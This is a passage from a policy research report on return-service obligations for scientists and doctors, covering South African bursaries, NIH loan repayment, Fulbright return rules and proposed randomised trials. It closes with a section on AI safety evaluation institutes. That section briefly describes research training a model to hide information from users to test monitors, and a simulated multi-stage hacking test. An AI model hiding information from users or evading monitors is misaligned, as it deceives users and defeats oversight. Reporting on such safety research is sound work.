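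Researchers might also use the change in terms since 2016 to estimate Y, the extra years at home that an obligation causes. They could compare how many scholars lived in Colombia under the old work requirement with how many did after the ministry dropped it. They would first need to know which rules applied to whom, because the newer regulation covers most borrowers and may include people who won their loans earlier.

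## Bonded service for doctors

Medicine has the longest record of service contracts, partly because a health ministry can check whether a bonded doctor is working in the right hospital. Colombia's science ministry, by contrast, has to judge whether a joint paper counts towards forgiving a loan. Governments can also usually tell which districts lack doctors. They often pay for the medical school and run the hospitals, so one contract can cover both the training and the job. *Development, Objectives and Operation of Return-of-Service Bursary Schemes* finds evidence of South African schemes from 1950, and Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009), in *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas*, reviewed programmes that began as early as 1930.

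### Types of service contract

Bärnighausen and Bloom describe five kinds of contract that pay health workers to serve in underserved areas, which are often poor or rural. The table also includes compulsory service, which needs no contract.

| Arrangement | When the person commits | What the person owes |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship with service | Before or early in training | Work, often with the option of buying out |
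| Loan with service | Before or early in training | Work and repayment |
| Service-option loan | Before or early in training | Either work or repayment |
| Loan repayment | After qualifying | Work, with payments usually following each period served |
| Direct payment | After qualifying | Work, with the money usually paid at the start |
| Compulsory service | Never, since the rule covers the whole profession | Work, whoever paid for the training |

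A scholarship with a buy-out clause resembles a service-option loan, but its administrators want the work more than the money, so they normally charge people who leave more than they would owe on a loan. By that standard, Indonesia's LPDP bond is closer to a service-option loan.

Loan repayment is easier to enforce than a scholarship obligation like LPDP's. A loan repayment programme that pays every three or six months can stop paying someone who leaves, whereas LPDP has to pursue them with letters and then debt collectors.

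Governments usually enforce compulsory service for doctors through the licence to practise. In Malawi, for example, medical graduates must complete an 18-month internship in the public sector before they can register fully (Mandeville, Hanson and colleagues, 2017, *Specialty training for the retention of Malawian doctors*). Physicists don't need a licence to work, so a science ministry can't enforce service from them in this way.

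### What the 2009 review found

Bärnighausen and Bloom found 43 studies, 34 of them on US programmes and only one from a developing country, South Africa. All 43 were observational. Most of the US studies were of the National Health Service Corps, a federal programme that places health workers in underserved areas.

Across 25 programmes with usable figures, 71% of the people due to serve had completed their service or were still serving (95% confidence interval 60–80%). Rates in individual programmes ranged from 33% to 100%. The average was 84% in programmes without a buy-out option and 67% in those with one, but only four programmes had no buy-out option and the difference was not statistically significant.

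After placement, participants were less likely than other health workers to stay in the same area in six of the seven studies that compared the two groups. But in 11 of 13 studies that looked at work in any underserved area, participants were more likely to do such work. Many doctors seem to have left the town where they served to work in another that was short of doctors.

These comparisons make the programmes look better than they are, because they include only participants who had served or were serving. Suppose 100 students sign contracts and 71 serve. Ten years later, 40 of those 71 work in underserved areas, as do five of the 29 who never served. The usual method gives a rate of 56% (40 out of 71), but the rate for everyone who signed is 45%. If half of comparable doctors without a contract work in such areas, the programme looks successful at 56% but harmful at 45%.

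Participants may also have wanted this kind of work before they joined. Only three of the 17 comparisons adjusted for whether the doctor grew up in an underserved area. Bärnighausen and Bloom concluded that the studies could not show that the programmes had increased the supply of health workers.

Evidence on wider effects was limited. One modelling study estimated that abolishing the National Health Service Corps would cut the number of doctors in underserved areas by 10–11%. Another found that communities with Corps clinicians gained more non-Corps primary care doctors than communities without them, which is some evidence that bonded doctors do not merely displace others. The only study of deaths found no clear relationship between mortality and the number of bonded doctors. Poorer and less healthy communities were less likely to get a bonded doctor.

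An earlier review of only ten studies, by Sempowski in 2004, had concluded that these programmes recruited people in the short term but were less successful at keeping them. Later work has not made the case for them much stronger. *Effectiveness of return-of-service schemes for human resources for health retention* (Mabunda, Durbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2015 review by Grobler and colleagues, which found that only one measure, Taiwan's introduction of universal health coverage, was effective at retaining rural health workers. That finding may reflect the shortage of good studies as much as any weakness in service contracts. The bigger change since 2009 is that cohort data from Africa are now available, and the results are much worse than the pooled 71%.

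### South Africa's missing doctors

South African provinces pay for students to train in the health professions. For each year of funding, the student owes the province a year of work in its public health service. Most train in South Africa, but some medical students go to Cuba. Anyone who defaults is supposed to repay the cost of the unserved years with interest.

Mabunda and colleagues tried to trace people whom South Africa, Botswana, Eswatini and Lesotho had funded between 2000 and 2010. Officials estimated there were about 14,000. The governments could produce records for 5,616, but only 1,116 of these had complete service histories, all from two mostly rural South African provinces, Mpumalanga and the Northern Cape. The team excluded 60 people, most of whom had failed or died during their studies, and followed the other 1,056 until March 2023.

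| Position in March 2023 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had completed the required service | 257 | 24% |
| Still serving the required term | 95 | 9% |
| Defaulted after some service | 429 | 41% |
| Defaulted without serving | 275 | 26% |

Bärnighausen and Bloom's pooled fulfilment rate of 71% includes people who were still serving. The comparable rate in these two provinces was 33%, less than half as high.

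Some of these defaulters still work in South Africa's public sector. Officials can see only their own province's staff on the payroll system, so they count a doctor who left Mpumalanga for a public hospital in Johannesburg as a defaulter. Mpumalanga still has a fair complaint against her.

Other defaults may have been the government's fault. Mabunda and colleagues report that short-term planning and budget shortfalls left some funded graduates without a post. The schemes also tended not to assign placements until students had finished their studies or internships. It is odd to count graduates as defaulters if the province that funded their training could not afford to employ them, but the records do not show how many of the 704 defaulters left for this reason.

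Doctors and pharmacists who did their internships outside the funding province defaulted more often than those who stayed (73% against 57%). If location caused this gap, moving six internships into the province would prevent about one default. But people who already planned to leave may have chosen internships elsewhere. Mabunda and colleagues wrongly conclude from the gap that a province must fund six people who intern elsewhere to get one who completes the contract.

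*Investing in health workers* (Mabunda, Durbach and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of costs, estimates that the two provinces spent $70.2 million on training and lost $33.6 million of it (48%) to default. The true loss to default is somewhat smaller, because the $33.6 million covers 763 people and the study counts only 697 defaulters. The other 66 appear to be mostly people who failed, died or became too ill to work. South Africa had no data on how much money it had recovered from defaulters.

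South African medical students who trained in Cuba defaulted less often than those who trained at home, but each cost about $260,000, more than five times as much. The total spent on each group, divided by the number of doctors who had completed their service or were still serving, was about $468,000 per doctor for Cuba and $200,000 for South Africa. The Cuban figure could still rise, because 53 of the 59 Cuban-trained doctors in that count had not finished their terms and could still default.

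Other schemes have had much lower default rates. Ten of 83 people defaulted on a non-government scheme for South Africa's public health service between 1999 and 2013. In Sri Lanka, 11–13% of doctors who trained as specialists defaulted over 29 years. The Sri Lankans were already doctors when they took on the obligation, so they had a better idea of the work they were agreeing to. Poor administration probably explains part of South Africa's much higher rate, although the other schemes may also have chosen people who were more likely to stay.

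### Service before training in Malawi

Malawi once sent its medical students abroad. So many stayed there that the country opened its own medical school in 1991, according to *Early career retention of Malawian medical graduates*. But when young doctors want to specialise, the country often has to send them to South Africa for some or all of their training.

Mandeville and colleagues modelled what would happen over 40 years if Malawi's government offered specialty training to every junior doctor willing to accept it. The options varied in where doctors trained and whether they first had to work in Malawi for two to five years. To predict how many would accept each offer, the researchers asked 148 Malawian doctors to choose between hypothetical jobs. The table compares some of the options with current policy, which is set at 1.00. Doctor-years are years worked in the public sector by any doctor,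 and specialist-years are those worked by specialists.

| Place of training | Service first | Doctor-years | Specialist-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | None | 1.07 | 5.90 |
| Malawi | 2 years | 1.07 | 3.96 |
| Malawi | 5 years | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| Malawi and South Africa | None | 1.17 | 6.16 |
| Malawi and South Africa | 5 years | 1.04 | 2.39 |
| South Africa | None | 0.78 | 5.80 |
| South Africa | 5 years | 0.99 | 2.31 |

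Malawi would lose more than a fifth of its doctor-years if everyone trained in South Africa without serving first. Requiring five years of service first would recover nearly all of that loss, but it would also deter applicants and delay training for those who accepted, so Malawi would gain far fewer specialists.

Training in Malawi was the most cost-effective way to expand. If doctors served for two years before training, the government would have to pay about a third more for each specialist-year than it does now, but would get four times as many. The best option for increasing doctor-years, training in Malawi after five years of service, raised the total by only 5%. To justify this option, the government would have to value a doctor-year at three and a half times what it currently pays.

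Requiring service before specialty training gives the government leverage without creating a debt. A doctor who leaves early loses her specialty place, so the government doesn't have to find her and recover money. The model overstates this advantage, however, because it assumes that nobody leaves during the service period and that everyone who trains abroad comes back for at least a year. South Africa's records give good reason to doubt both assumptions. Mandeville and colleagues themselves think two years would be more practical than five.

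### The US waiver for foreign doctors

Foreign doctors who come to US hospitals for graduate medical training on J visas must normally spend two years at home under section 212(e). Many can avoid this by working in a part of the United States that is short of doctors.

Congress created the best-known version of this waiver, the Conrad programme, in 1994. Under its usual terms, each state can recommend up to 30 doctors a year. Each doctor works full time for three years, usually on an H visa, in an area or for a population the federal government has designated as underserved. After completing the three years, she can seek permanent residence without having gone home, but if she leaves early without an accepted reason, the two-year rule applies to her again.

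The waiver replaces the obligation to return home with an obligation to serve in the host country. A Nigerian doctor who would have spent two years in Lagos spends three in rural Mississippi instead, and by then she may have a house there and children at school. For anyone who would otherwise have obeyed the rule, the waiver takes at least two years off Y, the term in the net-gain formula for the extra years at home that the rule causes. The home country loses less if she would have moved to Canada to avoid the rule, or gone home to a hospital without the equipment she needed to use her training.

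The waiver is still a reasonable policy for Mississippi, but it weakens the claim that the two-year rule exists to help poorer countries, since the US government waives the rule when its own patients need the doctor. The waiver also doesn't help research capacity in either country. The doctor has to treat patients for those three years, so someone who trained for a research career may have little time for research.

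The arrangement may not suit the doctors either. Australia also requires some foreign doctors to work in rural areas, and McGrail and colleagues (2012) found in a national survey that these doctors were very dissatisfied.

### Paying for years of research

Nearly all of this evidence is about clinical posts. Bärnighausen and Bloom left out incentives for research posts because they thought researchers and people who care for patients often have very different motives. In the Malawian model, a doctor who takes a full-time job at a research institute in Malawi has left the public sector, so her work there is given no value.

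The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run the closest thing to a test of service obligations in research. It repays the student debts of people who commit to research for a set time. Its current programme for researchers outside NIH repays up to $100,000 in return for two years of research, for at least 20 hours a week at a non-profit or government institution (NIH, 2026). The programme made 1,444 awards in 2025, averaging about $66,000.

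The most detailed evaluation concerns an older programme for scientists in NIH's own laboratories, most of whom were medical doctors. They committed to two or three years at NIH, and most could receive up to $35,000 a year. *The NIH Intramural Research Loan Repayment Program* (Glazerman, Silva and Seftor, 2005) compared about 400 participants with 645 scientists whom NIH hired in the same years, into the same institutes and job titles. About three-quarters of the two groups answered a survey about their careers. The adjusted gaps below account for differences in age, degree and other characteristics.

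| Years since starting at NIH | Still at NIH: participants | Still at NIH: others | Adjusted gap | Still in research: participants | Still in research: others | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 87% | 13 points | 99% | 93% | 6 points |
| 3 | 86% | 69% | 23 points | 93% | 86% | 12 points |
| 5 | 53% | 39% | 23 points | 80% | 77% | 6 points (not significant) |
| 10 | 34% | 15% | 16 points | 74% | 52% | 21 points |

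The contracts could explain much of the gap in the first three years. By year five, participants were still much more likely to be at NIH, but only slightly more likely to be in research of any kind. Most non-participants who left NIH had found research jobs elsewhere, so the programme seems to have affected where people did research more than whether they did it.

The large gap in research at year ten is less reliable. It is based on 203 people in the early cohorts, and a year earlier the adjusted gap was only about six points and not significant. The two years also cover partly different people, because each later year leaves out those who had joined too recently.

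The comparison is biased in favour of participants. More than half of them had not heard of the programme when they started at NIH, so they joined after they had been there for some time. A scientist who left after 18 months counts as a non-participant, although she might have applied in her third year if she had stayed. Because people had to stay long enough to join, participants look more loyal than they were. People who planned a research career may also have been more willing to sign up.

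There is no clear sign that loan repayment improved the research itself. Non-participants had stronger publication and tenure records, but adjusting for age and career stage removed or reversed this difference. The lasting difference in retention at NIH came from doctors rather than PhD scientists. This makes sense if debt pushes doctors towards private practice, where they can earn far more.

Comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants would be fairer, because both groups knew about the programme and wanted the money. Lauer (2019), in *Outcomes for NIH Loan Repayment Program Awardees*, describes an NIH analysis that does this, following the grants and publications of people who applied between 2003 and 2009 until 2017. The groups' outcomes could still differ because winners were chosen on merit, as with Europe's career grants.

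NIH postdoctoral fellowships also carry an obligation closer to a bond. The first year of support under a National Research Service Award creates an obligation of up to a year, which the fellow can meet through health-related research or teaching, or by completing a second year of the fellowship. Fellows who do none of these must repay the money. Jacob and Lefgren's estimate of about one extra paper per fellowship covers awards of this type, but it doesn't separate the effect of the obligation from that of the money. Working scientists can also meet the obligation so easily that it probably changes few careers.

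These programmes keep people in research without asking them to move to another country. Participants in the programme for NIH's own laboratories had to be US citizens or permanent residents. The design is useful for research capacity because participants must do research as their service, which LPDP's bond does not require. But even NIH could not guarantee a lasting career, and many participants in focus groups expected to leave soon after their contracts ended because permanent posts were scarce.

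### Binding people at twenty

South African students in the cohort study were typically about 20 when their funding started. Few people that age know which specialty they will want, whom they will marry or whether they will need to care for a parent, so students may have very different plans by the time their contracts require them to serve.

The burden also falls unevenly. South Africa's schemes aim to help students from poor families, who consent to the bond but may have no other way into medicine. Students whose parents can pay the fees are free to work wherever they like.

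Defenders of bonds usually reply that nobody has to accept the money. The student gets an education she might never have been able to afford, and some of the taxpayers who fund it live in districts without a doctor. A voluntary bond is also easier to defend than compulsory service, which binds people who never agreed to it. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), the philosopher Gillian Brock argues that poor countries may require limited service from graduates whose training they paid for. Her co-author, Michael Blake, replies that a state has no right to keep people's skills by stopping them from leaving.

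Blake's objection is strongest when leaving is impossible or ruinously expensive. A graduate who can repay the cost of her training with reasonable interest can still leave, and the government can use the money to train someone else. Triple repayment, as in Thailand's civil-service contract, is much harder to justify as compensation and seems designed to stop anyone from leaving.

Consent also depends on fair terms and on both sides keeping to them. Officials who run the schemes in Botswana, Lesotho and Eswatini said the policies were outdated and included some irrelevant and discriminatory conditions, according to *Identifying the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats (SWOT) of return-of-service bursary schemes*. If a government cannot offer a graduate suitable work within a reasonable time, it should release her from the contract, because it has not met its own obligations.

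Letting people commit later would answer much of the objection about age. Mabunda and colleagues cite studies in which health professionals who signed contracts after training were more likely to stay than those who signed as undergraduates, whose preferences had more time to change. Loan repayment works this way, but a student needs a loan first, and in many poor countries she could not get one. A government could instead offer a scholarship with a short obligation, then pay for further years of service once the graduate knows what the work involves.

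The case for a short obligation is even stronger in science. A doctor sent to a rural hospital she dislikes still practises medicine, but a biologist who spends eight years in a post without a laboratory may no longer be able to compete for research jobs when her obligation ends.

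## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. A blank cell means none of the studies covered so far measured that outcome. The last column rates how well the best study of each case isolates the effect of what it examined. None of these studies examined the obligation alone.

| Case | Instrument | Penalty or payment | Return or compliance | Research outcome measured | Strength of design |
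|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fulbright fellows | Visa rule attached to an award | No US work visa or permanent residence until two years at home | 64% of observed years at home, against 28% for controls | Little change on average, but about half as many papers for fellows from poorer countries | Moderate: matched pairs |
| Indonesia and Singapore | Bond | Repayment or damages | Indonesia: 44 confirmed or suspected breaches among about 600 people checked | | |
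| Becas Chile | Bond | Repayment | 63% of doctoral scholars in Chilean records in year seven | 0.76 more papers after ten years (not significant) | Strong, for award and obligation together |
| African HIV researchers | Training grant with return agreements | Re-entry grants | 57% later published from home | Colleagues' papers up about 5% | Moderate: difference-in-differences |
| China's Young Thousand Talents | Repatriation programme | About $75,000, plus research money | 86% of those selected took up posts | 27% more papers than matches abroad, and 2.4 times as many last-authored papers | Moderate: matched pairs |
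| Colombian scientists abroad | Forgivable loan and diaspora ties | Debt cancelled for joint research | | Colleagues' papers with foreign co-authors up about 20% in the first year | Moderate for the ties, none for the loan terms |
| Doctors | Bonds and loan repayment | Repayment with interest, or debts paid off | 71% in a mostly US review, 33% in two South African provinces | NIH scientists only: no significant gap in staying in research after five years | Weak: mostly cohorts without a fair comparison group |

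The return figures are percentages of different groups, so ranking them would be a mistake. China's 86% is a share of people who had applied to return, while South Africa's 33% is a share of funded students with complete records. Indonesia and Singapore rely heavily on financial penalties, but the table has no evidence on research for either country.

### The net gain from a Fulbright fellow

Fulbright fellows spent 36 percentage points more of their time at home than controls did. If the return rule caused the whole difference, it added about 3.6 years at home per fellow over a decade. This is Y in the net-gain formula, G = Y × (q + s − d). The same 3.6 years can be a gain or a loss, depending on the job a fellow finds and what she would have done from abroad:

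| | Research post, active colleagues | Teaching post, no colleagues in her field |
|---|---|---|
| Her papers per year at home (q) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Extra papers per year by colleagues (s) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Papers per year she would have contributed from abroad (d) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Net papers per extra year | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Net papers over 3.6 years | +4.7 | −1.1 |

The values in the first column are roughly what the studies suggest. People in Kahn and MacGarvie's sample averaged about ten papers each over nine to ten years, and the African study implies about half an extra paper a year from colleagues. The controls are a guide to d. Fellows and controls together averaged 3.5 papers with a home-country author, and fellows had more than twice as many as controls. A typical control therefore had just over two such papers, or about one every four years, and wrote some of them while living at home.

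The second column describes a less common kind of fellow, who would have kept up a partnership with a laboratory at home if she had stayed in the United States.

The value of Y changes the size of the result but not its sign. Allowing for the controls from China, India, South Korea and Taiwan cuts the gap to about 27 points, or 2.7 years, which gives a gain of 3.5 papers or a loss of 0.8. Both numbers shrink further if fellows were also keener than controls to go home. A stricter rule that kept the second fellow at home twice as long would double the loss.

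Since d seems to be low for most people, the average return probably adds to research at home. Even if she doesn't help her colleagues, a fellow with a d of 0.2 needs to write only one paper every five years for her country to break even. Some of the teaching jobs that Chilean scholars described might not leave room for even one paper in five years.

### Obligations, jobs and colleagues

Return rates varied widely under similar terms, which suggests that obligations were not the main reason people went home. In the African HIV researchers' programme, which also trained people from other regions, return rates ran from 31% for Indians to 100% for Peruvians and Thais. Completion of doctors' service contracts varied almost as widely. In Chile, scholars who studied at home with no obligation were more likely to appear in national records than those who had gone abroad and had to return. The Fulbright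 gap is too large to dismiss, so obligations probably do lead some people to return, but conditions at home seem to matter at least as much.

Those conditions probably also affect what people do after they return. China's recruits, who had posts and start-up money waiting, led more papers than the researchers they were matched with, whereas Fulbright fellows from poorer countries led fewer. Separate evidence suggests that funding matters even when scientists don't move abroad. Lyons describes a study by Ina Ganguli, which found that scientists who received grants soon after the Soviet Union collapsed did better research and were more likely to stay in research careers.

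Ganguli thought such grants probably work only where a country has more scientific talent than money to support it. Chile seems to fit, since its universities hired many more people with doctorates while research spending stayed at about the same share of GDP. A return obligation supplies people, so it makes most sense where scientists are scarcer than research money. A country short of both needs to fund laboratories as well as scientists.

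Incentives at home can also raise research output without bringing anyone back. Lyons cites research by Fry, Lynham and Tran, who found that Indonesian scientists published more in peer-reviewed journals after the country began ranking researchers by their publications. A researcher who simply compared output before and after Indonesia's bond could easily attribute that increase to the bond.

Researchers have measured effects on colleagues' research only in Africa, China and Latin America. Colleagues with few foreign contacts seem to gain the most. *Bridging the Gap* found this in Africa, and Fry and Ganguli cite a similar finding from a study of China's Thousand Talents programme by Ganguli and Zheng Wang. That study found that after a scientist returned, colleagues published more with foreign co-authors, but only at lower-ranked institutions. This may explain why Yang and colleagues found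 no such effect in China's State Key Laboratories.

Researchers who write papers with a foreign-trained scientist show larger gains. *Local Gains from Global Minds* (Ito, Chavarro and colleagues, 2025) compared Colombian and Brazilian researchers who had co-authored with such a scientist with similar researchers who had not. The first group published about 20 to 30% more. In Brazil, the gain was clearly larger when the foreign-trained co-author lived abroad or moved between countries than when they had returned for good. In Colombia, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

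These gains may come with a narrower range of research. In Colombia, after the first joint paper, the share of a researcher's papers that were mostly on new topics was about 18 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. In Brazil, it was about 23 points lower. In Africa, colleagues wrote more papers about HIV but no more about anything else. This narrower focus is useful if a government wants to build up one field, but less so if it wants scientists who can move to new problems.

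Returnees' own foreign ties seem to last, at least partly. Fulbright fellows wrote more papers with authors in both the United States and the home country than controls did, although the fellows eventually cited US work less. The studies disagree about whether local colleagues gain foreign ties that don't depend on the returnee.

### The African and Colombian findings

In the African data, the gain in colleagues' papers was 5.3%, and it was still 5.1% when Fry and Ganguli excluded papers written with the returnee. In the Colombian data, the gain in papers with foreign co-authors disappeared when Ito and colleagues excluded papers co-written by any Colombian with a foreign doctorate. African returnees therefore seem to introduce colleagues to collaborators who then work without them, while Colombian scientists with foreign doctorates seem to remain the link between their colleagues and foreign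 co-authors.

The two tests used different outcomes, but that can't explain much of their disagreement. Fry and Ganguli counted all papers, while Ito and colleagues counted only those with foreign co-authors. The later work on Colombia and Brazil also counted all papers, and the gains still did not last when the local researcher wrote without a mobile scientist.

Field is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ito and colleagues split their Colombian sample into science and engineering on one side and social sciences and humanities on the other, and found the same pattern in both. However, HIV research often involves large studies at many hospitals, which a local doctor can join without the person who first made the contact. A category as broad as science and engineering could hide that difference. The team could check by running the same test on Colombian biomedical researchers alone.

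Region seems an unlikely explanation. An Inter-American Development Bank summary reports that the foreign ties also disappeared in Brazil when papers involving mobile scientists are excluded, but South African scientists also often relied on a go-between who co-authored the same papers. In Muller, Cowan and Barnard's *The role of local colleagues in establishing international scientific collaboration*, only 20% of the South African cases fitted the usual picture of one individual with unique foreign ties.

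The studies also chose their comparison groups differently. Fry and Ganguli matched colleagues with scientists elsewhere on five years of earlier output. Ito and colleagues did not match individuals in this way, but they report no statistically significant difference between their two groups in average papers or citations at the same career stage. The later Colombian study did match individuals, and the two groups averaged 3.2 and 3.3 earlier papers, but the gains still faded. However, this matching kept only 828 of the 2,532 researchers who had worked with a mobile scientist, and these had far fewer co-authors than the full group, so the result may not hold for established researchers.

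Funding could matter a great deal, because US universities may have expanded their African projects at about the time trainees came home. Neither dataset can isolate this effect. Fry and Ganguli recorded only grants to recipients based in Africa, so a US-led project that employed local scientists would not appear in their grant data. To test for such an expansion, researchers would need data on each US university's annual spending at each African site.

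The results most likely differ because the studies define exposure differently. In Africa, a scientist counted as exposed if a returnee joined the same institution. Only about 1% of these colleagues ever wrote a paper with the returnee, so excluding joint papers could hardly change the average. In Colombia, exposure began with a joint paper, so excluding joint papers removed the event that defined the group.

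Both findings could be true of the same university. Suppose a returnee joins 100 local scientists, who then publish five more papers a year in total. Grace, one of the scientists, writes one of these papers with the returnee, and the other four come from foreign projects that the returnee told people about. Both methods exclude the joint paper. The African method still gives a gain of four papers because it covers all 100 scientists, while the Colombian method gives no gain because it covers only Grace.

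The tests also excluded different papers. The African test dropped those written with the returned trainee, while the Colombian test dropped those written with any mobile scientist. The African count would therefore still include a Ugandan's paper with some other compatriot who had trained in Britain, so some of the African gains could depend on other mobile scientists.

Ito et al. could test this explanation because their publication data include affiliations. They could count every local researcher at an institution as exposed when a scientist with a foreign doctorate arrives, then exclude joint papers and see whether any gain remains. The reverse test would not work well in Africa, where 1% of the 2,519 colleagues is only about 25 people.

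### Isolating the obligation from the money

Funders impose service obligations as a condition of an award, so people with an obligation have nearly always received money that the comparison group did not. Kahn and MacGarvie excluded controls with foreign government funding, so they compared fellows who had a government award and an obligation with controls who generally had neither. In Chile, applicants who narrowly missed the award also had neither, unless they found another sponsor. The African trainees had return agreements, but they also received training and, in many cases, research money at home.

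A scholarship for study abroad and its service obligation can have opposite effects on where recipients live. Suppose the scholarship lowers the share who live in their home country by 30 percentage points, and the obligation raises it by 25. A study of the two together would find a fall of five points and might conclude that the obligation does nothing.

A funder could solve the problem by giving every scholar the same award, having them all sign the standard contract, and then releasing half of them from the service obligation by lottery. Nobody would end up with worse terms than they had accepted. A second lottery could give half of each group a re-entry grant, payable only for research at home. The funder could then compare the four groups to measure the obligation's effect with and without the grant.

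If the funder holds the first draw for release before people start their studies, the results include any effect of the obligation on how hard students and supervisors work at the training. A draw at graduation excludes that effect and mainly measures the effect of having to go home. Neither version would count people whom the obligation deterred from applying. To measure that deterrent effect, the funder could advertise different terms in randomly chosen regions and compare the applications.

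The trial could estimate G without separate estimates of q, s and d. The funder could add up each group's contribution to research at home over ten years, wherever its members lived, and G would be the difference between the groups. The funder should count papers led from home, grants, students trained and colleagues' output, with and without joint papers.

A trial that randomly released half its scholars from the obligation would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in return from 70% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of papers varies more between people. If home-country papers are as unevenly spread as in the Fulbright data, where the standard deviation was about ten, detecting an average gap of two papers would take about 420 people in each group. Testing whether the obligation works better with a grant could take about four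 times as many. These sample sizes look manageable, since Indonesia's LPDP has funded more than 58,000 degree scholars. Persuading ministers to release half the participants would probably be harder than finding enough of them. Randomly assigning scholars to either two or four years of service might be easier to defend.

Neither of the trials Lyons proposes would test return-service obligations, because neither would vary the return terms. One involves the small research grants. The other would randomly assign mentors to people from poorer countries who are applying to graduate school or for postdoctoral posts, which could help show what training abroad does for science at home.

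The December 2024 revision of the US skills list offers a quicker test because it released people from a return requirement without changing the money they had received. Harvard International Office's *Two-year Home Residency Country List Change* (2024) reports that the revision cut the list from 81 countries to 45. Bloomberg Government's *Exchange Visa Skills List Updated with Eye on Foreign Talent* reports about 40,000 exchange visitors in designated fields, which should be more than enough for a study.

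Science was growing quickly in some of the countries that left the list, so a study should compare fields within each country as well as across countries. The skills-list requirement never applied to visitors whose field was never on their country's list, so their return rates show how return was changing for other reasons. The invented figures below illustrate this comparison for visitors without government funding.

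| Share living at home two years after the visit | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country dropped from the list, listed fields | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| Country dropped from the list, other fields | 40% | 36% | −4 points |
| Country still on the list, listed fields | 60% | 59% | −1 point |
| Country still on the list, other fields | 55% | 54% | −1 point |

In the country dropped from the list, the return rate fell by eight percentage points more in listed fields than in other fields, a difference that did not appear in the country that stayed on the list. Ending the requirement therefore lowered the return rate by an estimated eight points. Government-funded visitors from dropped countries provide a check because they are still subject to the requirement. If their return rate fell by just as much, something other than the change to the list was probably responsible.

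According to the law firm Duane Morris (2024), the new list covers countries with GDP per person below $7,500, and those between $7,500 and $14,999 if they are small or have substantial emigration. Researchers could also compare countries just above and just below these limits, but so few countries are close to either one that a single unusual case could change the result.

Either comparison would need visa records linked to later careers. Effects on where people live could be clear within a few years, but effects on papers and colleagues would take longer. The estimates would apply to a visa rule with waivers, which may affect people less than a bond with a large debt. Because the revision did not give anyone research money, only the trial could test whether an obligation works better with a re-entry grant.

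## AI safety research and evaluation outside the leading hubs

None of the seven cases involves AI safety, so applying their lessons to that field requires knowing what its researchers do and what they would need in their home countries. AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend and to limit the harm when they don't. Much of the work is programming and running experiments. For example, a researcher might train a small model to hide information from its users, then test whether a monitoring tool detects it.

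AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how it fails. It is a central task of the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023.

### How evaluators work

Ten of these institutes and governments have agreed on guidance for testing, which the UK's AI Security Institute outlines in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators first decide what they want to find out and choose tests that measure it. They then work on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a hacking task when given only a bare instruction may pass once it has the right software and more time. Evaluators also record their settings and scoring rules so that others can compare results, and keep logs to tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the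 test was broken.

Safety evaluation has become more expensive as AI systems have begun acting as agents, which run programs and use outside services on a person's behalf. Kim Myung-joo, who directs South Korea's AI Safety Institute, explained the change to the news site ZDNet Korea (김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). A fixed list of questions doesn't show what an agent will do, so evaluators have to watch it complete whole tasks in a simulated environment. In a test of hacking ability, the agent has to find a weakness, get into the system and reach a target. These tests take longer, and evaluators have to run them many times.

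Running a safety test more times gives a more precise estimate of how often a model succeeds. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) describes a test by the UK institute in which an OpenAI model attempted a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed the attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, it would run from 13% to 29%, but the test would need ten times as much computing power.

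Evaluators also need knowledge of whatever they are testing for. Kim pointed out that judging whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it makes teenagers addicted. The same model can also get different safety results in Korean and English. Scores from abroad may therefore not apply to a country's own users, which is one reason for it to want its own evaluators.

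Someone also has to use the results. The French institute advises evaluators with little time, computing power, access or expertise to start by asking which decision the work will inform, and for whom. South Korea's institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. The institute cannot approve or block a release.

### The leading hubs

The leading hubs are the United States, Britain and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, although Google DeepMind is based in London. China's developers are close behind. *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권, 2026) summarises Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. Frontier developers have large safety teams, so many of the field's jobs are in the few cities where those developers are based.

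Britain seems to have far more public AI safety evaluators than the United States or South Korea, although most frontier developers are American. In September 2026 a South Korean lawmaker released figures that put evaluation staff at 200 in Britain, 34 in the United States and six in South Korea, according to the business daily Edaily (*AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'*, 2026).

### The international network

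Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Brazil are not members.

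The new name reflects a narrower focus on measuring AI systems. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026, each time alongside a large AI research conference. Its first guidance document, finished around the time of the Seoul meeting, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models. Members plan to work next on testing agents.

Smaller members contribute to this work as authors. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should publish. Singapore also offers Moonshot, an open-source testing tool, and Japan's institute has released its own tool and datasets, according to AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. A returning researcher in a country with a small institute would therefore not have to build every test from scratch.

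Sharing methods doesn't give members of the network access to one another's models. The US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it.

### South Korea's institute

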